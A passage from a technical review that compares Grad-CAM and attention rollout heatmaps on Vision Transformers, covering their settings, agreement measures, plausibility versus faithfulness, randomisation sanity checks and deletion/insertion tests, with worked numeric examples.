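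*GMAR* criticises the mean for diluting important heads with less relevant ones, and proposes weighting the heads by gradients. Heads do differ a great deal, as *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) showed by removing them one at a time. In one second-layer head, every patch attends to the patch directly above it. Removing this head strongly affected the layer's own output but barely changed the final predictions. Removing one first-layer head while the model classified a macaw pushed the correct class out of the top five. The mean gives both kinds of head equal weight. The maximum doesn't solve this, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on the patch above would keep that weight in full.

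Gildenblat's package can also discard the smallest attention weights. The Dutch study discarded 80% of them. It also shows an example with 90% discarded and calls the result "more crisp and informative". A crisper heatmap is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. For example, many small weights on the same patch can add up to a large share of the attention. *There is More to Attention* (2025) proposes a statistical filter for attention weights, so which weights to keep is still an open question.

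Another setting is the weight of the residual connection, also called the skip connection, which the usual formula sets to one half. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) note that some methods omit either the identity matrix or the step that makes each row add up to one, or both. In the four-patch example, the usual formula scores the grass at 0.175 and the dog at 0.15. Without the identity matrix, both score 0.2, because the calculation then leaves out what the classification token gathered in layer 1.

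The difference can grow in a deeper network. Multiplying by an attention matrix replaces each token's row with a weighted average of all the rows. Over many layers the rows tend to become alike, so the classification token's heatmap ends up close to the one any patch token would give. Adding the identity matrix slows this because each token keeps part of its own row.

The last setting is which layers to include. Mehri and colleagues tested this on DecompX, a method that follows each patch's contribution through the network to the chosen class. Starting from the first layers gave noisy heatmaps. Starting later improved them considerably, but the best starting layer was hard to choose, so they added up the results from every starting layer in the second half of the network. DecompX does not multiply attention matrices as rollout does, so this is only indirect evidence that rollout would benefit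 from skipping early layers.

Settings that suit one network may also fail on another. Mehri and colleagues tried two methods that apply rollout's multiplication to other tables of scores. ALTI-Rollout gave almost entirely blank heatmaps on a ViT-Base and did worse than a random ranking of the patches, but it was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. GlobEnc-Rollout's scores vanished on EVA Large but not on the ViT-Base. The researchers attribute this to multiplying small numbers across many layers. Plain rollout avoids the problem as long as every row adds up to one, so a user who discards weights should check that the software rescales the rows afterwards.

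### Two methods, two versions or two models

Two heatmaps can differ because they come from different methods, different versions of one method, or different networks. Papers present all three comparisons the same way, as side-by-side overlays.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) applies Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout to several kinds of ViT. For the same model and image, the two heatmaps differ only because of the methods and their settings. Grad-CAM heatmaps from two different models may also differ because of what each model learned. The paper's results do not carry over directly to plain rollout, which has no target class.

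The terrier heatmaps come from two versions of one method. Disagreement between versions is a useful baseline for judging disagreement between methods. If applying Grad-CAM one layer earlier or later changes the heatmap as much as switching to rollout does, the difference between the methods is not the main problem.

Comparisons between Grad-CAM on a convolutional network and attention on a ViT are the most likely to mislead. In *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation*, Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025) built two models that help a robot work out whether a speaker is addressing the robot or a person to its left or right. Both models use the speaker's face and body pose, but the first processes the face with a convolutional network and the second with a ViT. They trained the two models separately, then made heatmaps of the face with Grad-CAM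 for the first and with raw attention weights, without rollout, for the second.

The attention heatmaps looked clearer and matched the position of the face better. Bečková and colleagues suggested that Grad-CAM's gradients were imprecise because they had to pass through a recurrent network that combines the video frames. That may be right, but the convolutional network may also have relied on different parts of the picture. The two models were about equally accurate, with F1 scores of 0.795 and 0.794, but they could still have used different evidence. Bečková and colleagues caution that each method has its own settings, and that the best heatmaps are hard to pick without a reliable numerical test.

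Running Grad-CAM on the ViT as well would have helped separate these explanations. Comparing the resulting heatmap with the attention heatmap would show the effect of the method, and comparing it with the Grad-CAM heatmap from the convolutional network would mostly show the effect of the model. The second comparison wouldn't work with rollout because a convolutional network of this kind has no attention matrices.

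### What a caption must state

A reader needs enough detail to produce the same heatmap again. For Grad-CAM on a ViT, Wall and colleagues ask for the layer and feature, the output whose gradient the software computes, the treatment of the classification token, the way it combines channels and heads, and the step that turns the result back into an image. A sufficient caption might read:

> We computed Grad-CAM for "dog" from the score before softmax, using the patch tokens after the first normalisation in layer 12 of ViT-B/16. We removed the classification token and averaged the gradients over the 196 patches. We applied ReLU after summing the channels. We then resized the 14 by 14 grid with bilinear interpolation and scaled the values from 0 to 1.

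A caption for rollout needs different details:

This attention rollout map has no target class. It uses the same ViT-B/16 model, weights, grid, interpolation and scaling as the Grad-CAM map. Rollout covers layers 1 to 12 and uses ½A + ½I in each, where A is the mean attention over the 12 heads and I is the identity matrix. No attention is discarded. The map shows the classification token's row of the rollout matrix, without the token's entry for itself.

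Both captions also depend on the paper identifying the trained model, since two networks with the same architecture can have different weights. Authors who are short of space can cite a work that specifies all the settings, then list any they changed. The original Grad-CAM paper doesn't specify them all for a ViT, because it describes feature maps and gives no rule for choosing among tokens, layers and heads. A link to a software library is enough only if the paper also states the settings.

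## Measuring how far two heatmaps disagree

Two heatmaps can look different only because their colour scales differ, or look alike even though they rank the patches differently. Calculating their agreement avoids judging it by eye, but there are several ways to do this, and the same pair can count as similar under one and different under another.

### What users count as disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies what they meant by disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

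Most of them (21) said that two explanations disagree when their top features differ, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen saw a disagreement when a feature counted towards the output in one explanation and against it in the other. One participant had seen this happen with bankruptcy in a loan denial. Eighteen mentioned differences in the order of the top features, and 16 mentioned differences in the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

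Almost all of them (24) said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, and this also applies to heatmaps. In the four-patch example, the dog has a rollout score of 0.15, which is a share of attention, and a Grad-CAM score of 2 for "dog", which depends on the size of features and gradients. The difference between these scores is meaningless, so a measure of agreement has to use ranks, regions or rescaled values.

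The interviews covered explanations in general, and people may read pictures differently from a list of loan features. A user looking at 196 patches is more likely to notice a bright area than the order of the top ten patches.

### Six measures based on ranks and signs

Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top *k* features, which here are patches. Let T₁ and T₂ be the sets of the *k* highest-scoring patches in the two heatmaps, r₁(i) and r₂(i) the ranks of patch i, and s₁(i) and s₂(i) the signs of its scores. The vertical bars count the patches in a set:

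feature agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

rank agreement = |{i in T₁ ∩ T₂ : r₁(i) = r₂(i)}| / k

sign agreement = |{i in T₁ ∩ T₂ : s₁(i) = s₂(i)}| / k

signed rank agreement = |{i in T₁ ∩ T₂ : r₁(i) = r₂(i) and s₁(i) = s₂(i)}| / k

All four measures range from 0 to 1. When scores are signed, Krishna and colleagues choose the top features by magnitude, so the top features can include strongly negative ones.

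The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, which can be the whole image. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With r̄ as the average rank, it is:

ρ = Σᵢ (r₁(i) − r̄)(r₂(i) − r̄) / √[Σᵢ (r₁(i) − r̄)² × Σᵢ (r₂(i) − r̄)²]

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all patch pairs for which the same patch scores higher in both heatmaps.

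In the four-patch example, rollout ranks the cat first, then the grass, the dog and the sky. Grad-CAM for "dog" ranks the dog first and the grass second. The cat and the sky tie at zero, so each gets 3.5, the average of ranks 3 and 4.

| Measure | Rollout and Grad-CAM for "dog" | Rollout and Grad-CAM for "cat" | Expected from random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
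| Feature agreement, top 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement, top 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.33 or 0.5 | 0.83 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | −0.11 | 0.95 | 0 |

For "dog", the two heatmaps have different top patches but share one of their top two. Two random rankings of four patches would also share one of their top two on average. For "cat", the heatmaps agree almost perfectly, so an agreement figure needs to be reported with the class Grad-CAM explained.

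### Signs and ties

Sign agreement and signed rank agreement aren't useful for comparing Grad-CAM with attention rollout. Rollout scores are never negative, and Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Among patches with positive scores, sign agreement therefore equals feature agreement, and signed rank agreement equals rank agreement.

Leaving out the ReLU does not solve the problem. Grad-CAM then gives the cat −1.5 for "dog", the second-largest score by magnitude. The cat is also in rollout's top two, but with a positive score, so sign agreement is 0. Rollout can't show whether the cat counts for or against "dog", so the two methods only appear to conflict on this.

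The ReLU also creates ties at zero, and software that breaks them arbitrarily can change the result. In the "dog" heatmap, the rank correlation is 0.2 if the cat is placed above the sky and −0.4 if the sky is placed above the cat. Averaging the tied ranks gives the −0.11 in the table. Pairwise rank agreement has two possible values in the table because the formula tests only whether the first patch scores higher, so whether the tie between the cat and the sky counts as a match depends on which one the software lists first.

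How the software treats negative values can reverse the sign of the correlation. If it skips the ReLU and ranks the signed values, the correlation for "dog" is −0.4. If it takes absolute values instead, the cat's −1.5 becomes 1.5, the second-highest score, and the correlation rises to 0.4. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) took absolute values of all heatmaps before comparing 13 methods. This makes no difference to ordinary Grad-CAM or rollout, but it matters for methods with negative scores.

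### Overlapping regions

A user who sees bright areas rather than ranks may prefer to compare regions. This means choosing a threshold and marking every patch or pixel above it. Intersection over union (IoU) then divides the area that both heatmaps mark by the area that at least one of them marks:

IoU = |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁ ∪ M₂|

Here M₁ and M₂ are the marked regions. The Dice coefficient divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. When the regions are the same size, Dice equals feature agreement, and IoU is lower unless the regions match exactly or don't overlap at all. For the top two patches in the "dog" comparison, Dice is 0.5 and IoU is 0.33.

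Thresholds are often a fraction of the highest value in the heatmap. In the "dog" example, the result depends heavily on this fraction:

| Threshold, as a share of the highest value | Rollout marks | Grad-CAM marks | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Dog, cat, grass, sky | Dog, grass | 0.5 |
| 40% | Dog, cat, grass | Dog | 0.33 |
| 50% | Cat, grass | Dog | 0 |

The regions also differ in size because rollout spreads its scores more evenly. Nishankar and colleagues measured this on ViT-B/16 with a sparseness score based on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few positions hold nearly all of the total. Grad-CAM scored 0.706 and rollout 0.126. They warn that low resolution alone can make a heatmap score as sparser, but on this model both methods start from a 14 by 14 grid, so resolution is unlikely to explain the gap.

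If one heatmap marks 10% of the image and the other 60%, IoU can't exceed one sixth, even when the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger one. Marking the same number of patches in both heatmaps, for example the top 20%, removes this limit, but it also hides that one heatmap is more diffuse, which the user may want to know.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two heatmaps as pictures and needs no threshold. Its designers made it to measure how much a digital image has degraded. For heatmaps x and y, it is:

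SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The μ terms are the average values of the two heatmaps, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually computes the index in a small window, slides the window across the image and averages the results. Identical heatmaps give 1, and the lowest possible value is −1.

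Unlike rank correlation, SSIM depends on how the software rescales the heatmaps. If we treat the four patches as one window and ignore the constants in the formula, the SSIM for "dog" is about −0.20 when the highest value in each heatmap is scaled to 1. If the software also sets the lowest value to 0, as is common, the SSIM is −0.26. The rank correlation is −0.11 in both cases.

SSIM can also overstate agreement between heatmaps that are mostly dark. If both are zero throughout a window, only the constants in the formula remain and the index is exactly 1. Two heatmaps that each have one small bright spot, in opposite corners, can therefore get a high average. This is less of a problem with rollout, which is rarely close to zero over large areas unless the software discards small weights.

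Researchers often report SSIM together with a rank correlation. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, describe a test that uses both to compare heatmaps made before and after randomising a layer of the network. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps from a ViT with human annotations using SSIM, Spearman's coefficient and Dice. The same formulas can compare two methods, but scores against human annotations measure plausibility.

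Different measures can lead to the same conclusion. Agarwal (2020) used SSIM, Spearman's coefficient and a correlation of edge directions to compare heatmaps made by the same method with different settings, averaging each measure over 1,000 pairs of heatmaps. One group of methods was more stable than its counterparts on all three measures.

### Choices that change the verdict

*k* affects each measure differently. Feature agreement is always 1 when *k* includes every patch, and for random rankings it averages *k* divided by the number of patches. On a grid of 196 patches, that average is about 0.05 for the top 10 and 0.5 for the top 98. A feature agreement of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of similarity for the top 10 but no evidence for the top 98. Rank agreement does not have to rise with *k*. In the "dog" example, it is 0 for the top patch, 0.5 for the top two and 0.33 for the top three.

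Patch size can matter just as much. Suppose we merge the dog and cat patches into one large patch and the grass and sky patches into another, adding their scores. Rollout gives these 0.475 and 0.275, and Grad-CAM for "dog" gives them 2 and 0.25. The correlation is now 1 because both heatmaps rank the large patches in the same order, and the disagreement is hidden inside the patch that contains both animals. If we merge the dog with the grass and the cat with the sky instead, the correlation is −1.

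Smoothing usually makes nearby bright spots overlap. Suppose one heatmap marks only the second patch in a row of five, and the other marks only the third. The marked regions don't overlap, so IoU is 0. If we replace each value with the average of itself and its neighbours, the first heatmap covers patches one to three and the second covers two to four. IoU is now 0.5 if we count every patch above zero. The higher score may be reasonable if a shift of one patch is unimportant, but the smoothing has added no information about the network.

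Enlarging a heatmap also smooths it. A 224 by 224 overlay has 50,176 pixels, but on ViT-B/16 they are all interpolated from 196 values. A significance test that treats the pixels as independent would make a weak correlation look far more certain than it is. Comparing the original grids avoids this.

It is best to fix these settings before looking at the results and to report agreement for several values of *k* or several thresholds. Random rankings are a minimal baseline, but they don't account for the fact that some methods favour the middle of the frame. A stricter baseline compares the Grad-CAM heatmap of one photograph with the rollout heatmap of another. If these agree nearly as much as two heatmaps of the same photograph, most of the agreement does not come from what is in the picture.

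### What Krishna and colleagues found

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six explanation methods on four datasets. Two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter parts of the input and fit a simple model to how the output changes. The other four use gradients with respect to the input: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They didn't test Grad-CAM or attention rollout. The figures below come from the 2022 version. The journal version, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), reports six predictive models instead of eight and still finds that the methods often disagree.

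Two of the datasets were tables, one describing criminal defendants by 7 features and the other describing loan applicants by 20. On the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants when explaining a neural network. Agreement was generally lower on the loan data. It was lower still on news texts, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

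Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features because more rankings are possible. Part of this effect comes from the measures. For the defendants, they compared the top 5 of 7 features. Any two such sets share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

For images, they used a ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, called super-pixels, taken from the dataset's segmentation of each photograph. The two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Even signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six measures, was 0.82.

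The gradient methods scored individual pixels, so Krishna and colleagues compared them only by rank correlation. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so their pixel rankings were practically unrelated. The other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. The researchers concluded that disagreement could vary considerably with the granularity of the image representation.

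That seems plausible, but the experiment changes both the type of method and the size of the regions. LIME and KernelSHAP might agree well on smaller regions too, because they work in similar ways, and averaging the gradient heatmaps over the super-pixels might make them agree more. Neither result predicts how well Grad-CAM and rollout agree on a ViT, where both score patches but compute different quantities.

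*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a difference between methods is informative only if they explain the same quantity under the same conditions. It proposes first checking that both methods use the same model output and the same feature size, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors. Grad-CAM and rollout fail the first check because rollout has no target output, so under this protocol their disagreement is not evidence that either method has malfunctioned. The disagreement is still a practical problem for a user who reads both heatmaps as explanations of "dog".

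### Agreement on Vision Transformers

*Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement between six methods on a ViT. Two of them, attention rollout and Beyond Attention, use the attention matrices. The others were LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. The study did not include Grad-CAM. The images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

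The researchers set negative scores to zero, normalised the heatmaps and converted them into black-and-white regions, using a threshold that adapts to each heatmap. Gradient methods leave many scattered bright pixels, so they also filled the gaps between these pixels, a step called morphological closing. This makes the regions easier to compare with patches, but the agreement figures then depend partly on how much was filled.

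In addition to IoU, they proposed a measure called the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio of M₁ by M₂ = |M₁ ∩ M₂| / |M₁|

Coverage is the share of one region that lies inside the other, so its value depends on which region is being covered. In the four-patch example with a threshold of 10%, rollout covers all of the Grad-CAM region for "dog", while Grad-CAM covers only half of the rollout region. The IoU of 0.5 does not show that one region lies inside the other.

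Agreement was low overall, except between methods that work in similar ways (LIME with KernelSHAP, and Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP). KernelSHAP's regions covered 61% of LIME's, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how large KernelSHAP's regions were, because a random region filling 61% of the image would be expected to cover as much. The same caution applies to rollout, which tended to mark broad areas. Beyond Attention marked more compact areas, which often lay inside the other methods' regions, particularly rollout's.

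Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP had little in common with the attention and perturbation methods. This is the closest result to a comparison of Grad-CAM with rollout, so low agreement between those two would be unsurprising. But Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP score pixels by their effect on the output, whereas Grad-CAM combines the features of a late layer on the patch grid, so its agreement with rollout could be higher or lower than theirs.

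### When agreement is a bad sign

High agreement is undesirable when the heatmaps are supposed to explain different classes. *CASE* (2025), which proposes a class-specific method for convolutional networks, measures the top-*k* overlap between heatmaps for different classes on the same image. A method fails this test if it highlights the same regions for every class. In the paper's example, Grad-CAM produced nearly identical heatmaps for the two most probable classes, although it is meant to be class-specific. Rollout is class-agnostic, so it would fail the test on every image.

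If Grad-CAM for "dog" agrees with rollout, a Grad-CAM heatmap for "cat" is a useful check. If that heatmap agrees with rollout just as closely, Grad-CAM may not be separating the classes, and its agreement for "dog" is weak evidence of what supports that class.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely) questions whether any one explanation method can serve as the standard for judging others. Either Grad-CAM or rollout may be wrong, so neither can be the standard for the other.

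Two heatmaps can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose a ViT labels a picture "dog" because of the lawn, and information about the lawn moves into the dog's patch token in an early layer. Grad-CAM then marks the dog, and rollout may mark it too if it traces too little of the token's content back to the lawn. The top patches match and the rank correlation may be close to 1, but the classifier would have given the same label without the dog. The formulas in this section can't detect this error because none of them includes the classifier's output.

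## Two standards for a good heatmap, plausibility and faithfulness

Grad-CAM and attention rollout can agree and both be wrong, so a user also needs a way to judge each heatmap on its own. Some tests measure plausibility, or how well a heatmap matches a person's expectations, while others measure faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model used. The two kinds of test can rank the same pair of heatmaps in opposite orders.

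### Why landing on the object is not enough

People who prefer a heatmap on the dog to one on the lawn reason in four steps:

1. The photograph shows a dog, and the classifier labelled it "dog".
2. A classifier that gives the right label has used the dog.
3. A good heatmap marks what the classifier used.
4. This heatmap marks the dog, so it is a good heatmap.

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 2 is the assumption that the user wanted to check in the first place.

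Step 4 has a weakness even when step 2 is true, because a heatmap can cover the dog by luck. For example, a method that always marks the middle of the frame would often cover the dog.

Suppose a ViT has learned to rely mainly on lawns. We show it a picture with four patches (a dog, a lawn, a fence and the sky), and it gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. We then remove one patch at a time and compare the results with two heatmaps:

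| Patch | Probability of "dog" without it | Drop | Score in the dog heatmap | Score in the lawn heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lawn | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fence | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The lawn heatmap is more faithful, but it looks like a mistake. A user who rejects it for that reason misses the warning that the classifier may fail on a photo of a dog indoors.

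Yona and Greenfeld created a controlled version of this problem with pictures that each contain a digit and a shape. They trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The correct heatmap for a picture therefore depends on which model it explains. A person's outline of the digit would be a good standard only for the first model.

### Measures of plausibility

Plausibility measures compare a heatmap with a region that a person has marked. One such measure, the pointing game, is the share of pictures in which the heatmap's brightest point lies inside that region. If the marked region is a dog, a heatmap with one bright pixel on the dog therefore counts as much as one that covers the whole animal.

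Energy in mask uses the whole heatmap. It divides the sum of the values inside the marked region M by the sum of all values, where h(i) is the value at position i:

energy in mask = Σ h(i) for i in M / Σ h(i) for all i

A heatmap with the same value everywhere gets a score equal to the share of the picture that the object fills. A score of 0.6 is therefore impressive for an object that fills 10% of the picture, but no better than a uniform heatmap's score for one that fills 60%.

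A third approach thresholds the heatmap and measures its overlap with an expert's outline, using IoU or Dice. The formulas are the same as for comparing two heatmaps, and the result depends on the threshold in the same way.

Some studies instead count the pixels on which the heatmap and the outline match, including those that neither marks. This makes a large difference when the object is small. In the example, suppose the annotator has outlined the dog patch and we mark every patch that reaches half of the heatmap's highest value:

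| Measure | Dog heatmap | Lawn heatmap | Blank heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss | No brightest point |
| Energy in mask | 0.60 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| IoU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of matching patches | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The dog heatmap scores better than the lawn heatmap on all four measures, although the classifier relies mainly on the lawn. On the last measure, even a blank heatmap scores better than the lawn heatmap, because the blank heatmap matches the outline on the three patches without a dog.

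Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, used this kind of pixel matching on chest X-rays and mammograms. They compared radiologists' annotations with rollout heatmaps from a ViT and occlusion heatmaps from a ResNet-50. Occlusion covers parts of the image with a grey square and records the effect on the output. On the X-rays, the heatmaps matched the annotations on 94.72% of pixels for the ViT and 88.07% for the ResNet. On the mammograms, the figures were 96.96% and 94.85%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the ViT's attention was not misplaced.

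The figures are weak evidence for this. If a lesion covers 5% of an X-ray, a blank heatmap matches the annotation on 95% of the pixels. The comparison also changes the network and the heatmap method at the same time. Most importantly, the match with the annotations doesn't show whether the ViT's output depended on the regions that rollout marked. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists differ in what they mark, and that the boxes drawn on the X-rays include irrelevant pixels.

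Another standard is a record of where people look. *There is More to Attention* compared heatmaps from ViTs with eye-tracking data for photographs of Mexican buildings, and with mouse-pointing data for SALICON, a collection of scenes with several objects. On the buildings, the average correlation with the human data was 0.41 for rollout and 0.39 for Grad-CAM, a small difference given how much the scores varied between pictures. On SALICON, the averages were 0.55 for rollout and 0.63 for Grad-CAM.

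However, a different measure reversed the order on SALICON. It is based on whether a heatmap is brighter at the points people looked at than elsewhere, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Rollout scored 0.57 and Grad-CAM 0.498. So even which heatmap is more plausible can depend on the measure.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on the trained network at all, which is a more basic requirement than faithfulness. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it learned about dogs, so a heatmap that stays the same afterward can't have explained what the network learned.

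They computed a heatmap from the trained network, then randomised the weights of the top layer and computed it again. They continued downwards, one layer or block at a time, until the whole network was random, a procedure called cascading randomisation. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared the heatmaps using Spearman's rank correlation, SSIM and a correlation of edge directions. The largest network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the others were small networks for recognising handwritten digits and clothing.

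In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the small networks until they were more than 95% accurate on the training pictures. The networks could only do this by memorising the pictures, because the labels no longer matched the content. If a heatmap looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it does not reflect the relationship between pictures and labels.

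Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. Both produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how much of the network was random.

Some of the heatmaps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. For a photograph of a bird, such a heatmap traces the bird's outline and looks convincing. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at heatmaps is a poor way to tell whether they depend on the model.

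Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed. This might be because SSIM can overstate the similarity of smooth or mostly dark heatmaps, but then Grad-CAM's result depends partly on the measure used.

### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld found that the results also depend on the pictures. If a picture shows one object on an empty background, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both mark that object because there is little else to mark. When they repeated the test on pictures with several objects, Guided Backpropagation passed. Based on this test, they saw no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

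*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) criticised randomising a network from the top layer down. When only the top layers have been randomised, the layers below still produce their trained features. Channels with large values are likely to contribute strongly to the output even after the weights above them are randomised, which limits how much a heatmap can change.

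In Grad-CAM, if a channel has a value of 10 on the dog and 1 on the sky, any positive weight, trained or random, leaves the dog ten times as bright as the sky. The effect is weaker with many channels, but places where most features are large tend to stay bright.

Binder and colleagues also found that randomisation tests rank explanation methods differently from measures of faithfulness based on the model's output. They concluded that the tests are not a suitable way to rank these methods.

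*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. A program could use a network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a heatmap. The noise would change completely whenever the weights did, so it would pass the test even though it explains nothing.

Recent studies still use randomisation, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 as a complementary check and acknowledged the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes each explanation as a set of weighted paths back through the network and measures how much the paths change under cascading randomisation. The paths could differ clearly between the trained and randomised networks even when the heatmaps looked alike. A stable heatmap therefore does not prove that the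 calculation behind it stayed the same, because a heatmap reduces many paths to one number per position.

### Would rollout pass?

Adebayo and colleagues could not include rollout, which appeared two years later. There seems to be no published randomisation test of plain rollout on a ViT, but part of the result follows from its formula. Cascading randomisation starts with the final classifier, which rollout doesn't use, so the first step would leave the heatmap unchanged even though it would make the network's predictions useless. Randomising the last layer's feed-forward network would not change the heatmap either.

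The heatmap should change once the randomisation reaches the queries and keys, because the attention weights depend on them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) supports this for a different attention-based method. When it randomised the linear layers of the attention modules in a small DeiT from the top down, the original heatmaps disappeared.

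So rollout would fail a test of whether its heatmap depends on the final classifier, and would probably pass the same test for the attention layers. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers, chosen at random, in each of its networks, which include two sizes of ViT. Using this method on rollout would avoid starting with the classifier, which can't affect the heatmap.

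The choice of similarity measure would matter too. If random queries and keys are small, the attention weights in those layers are almost equal, and rollout gives nearly the same value to every patch. Cosine similarity, which divides the sum of the products of matching values by the product of the two vectors' lengths, can still be high in that case. In the earlier example, rollout gave the four patches 0.15, 0.325, 0.175 and 0.10. The cosine similarity between this heatmap and a uniform one is 0.91, even though the uniform heatmap doesn't rank the patches, so a rank correlation would be a better choice.

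### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness by changing the picture. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the patches from the highest heatmap score to the lowest.
2. Record the model's probability for the class in the complete picture.
3. Remove the highest-ranked patches and record the probability again. Poolpol and colleagues removed 5% of the patches at a time.
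4. Continue until no patches are left.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of patches removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If the heatmap ranks the important patches first, the probability falls early and the area is small. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a large area is better.

Suppose the ViT that relies on lawns gives the probabilities below. Each step removes or restores one patch, which is 25% of the picture.

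| Share removed or restored | Deletion, dog heatmap | Deletion, lawn heatmap | Insertion, dog heatmap | Insertion, lawn heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Area** | **0.40** | **0.30** | **0.64** | **0.71** |

We split the area under the curve into four strips, each 0.25 wide. The height of a strip is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For deletion with the lawn heatmap, the heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. They add up to 1.20, and multiplying by 0.25 gives an area of 0.30. With the dog heatmap, the heights are 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10, which give an area of 0.40.

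The lawn heatmap does better on both tests, although it scored lower on plausibility. All of the difference comes from the first patch, because after two patches the same ones have been removed or restored for both heatmaps. The later parts of a curve often give little information about the brightest regions, so Poolpol and colleagues also report the area for only the first 30%.

The tests use only the order of the patches, so a heatmap that gives the dog 0.60 and the lawn 0.20 gets the same area as one that gives them 0.35 and 0.33. The result also depends on whether the probability is for the predicted class or the correct class, which matters when the model is wrong.

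A heatmap method can score better than random without using the model. *There is More to Attention* tested a baseline that marks the centre of every picture without using the classifier. The paper scored heatmaps on ImageNet by comparing the effect of removing the most relevant regions first with that of removing the least relevant first. The centre heatmap scored 1.26, a random one 0.02, and the best method 8.69. ImageNet pictures often have their object near the centre, so the centre heatmap ranks some important regions correctly. A method should therefore score clearly better than both baselines.

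### The problem with painted-over pictures

These tests usually "remove" pixels by painting over them with black, grey or the picture's average colour. The main objection is that the resulting pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because of the painted squares rather than the missing information. The classifier might even detect a black square on the lawn as a feature of some other class.

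Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, show how strong this effect can be. They painted over the pixels in a photograph of a linnet in the order given by three heatmaps, one of them random. With all three, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were covered. The random heatmap therefore scored nearly as high as the other two when the whole confidence curve was summarized in one number.

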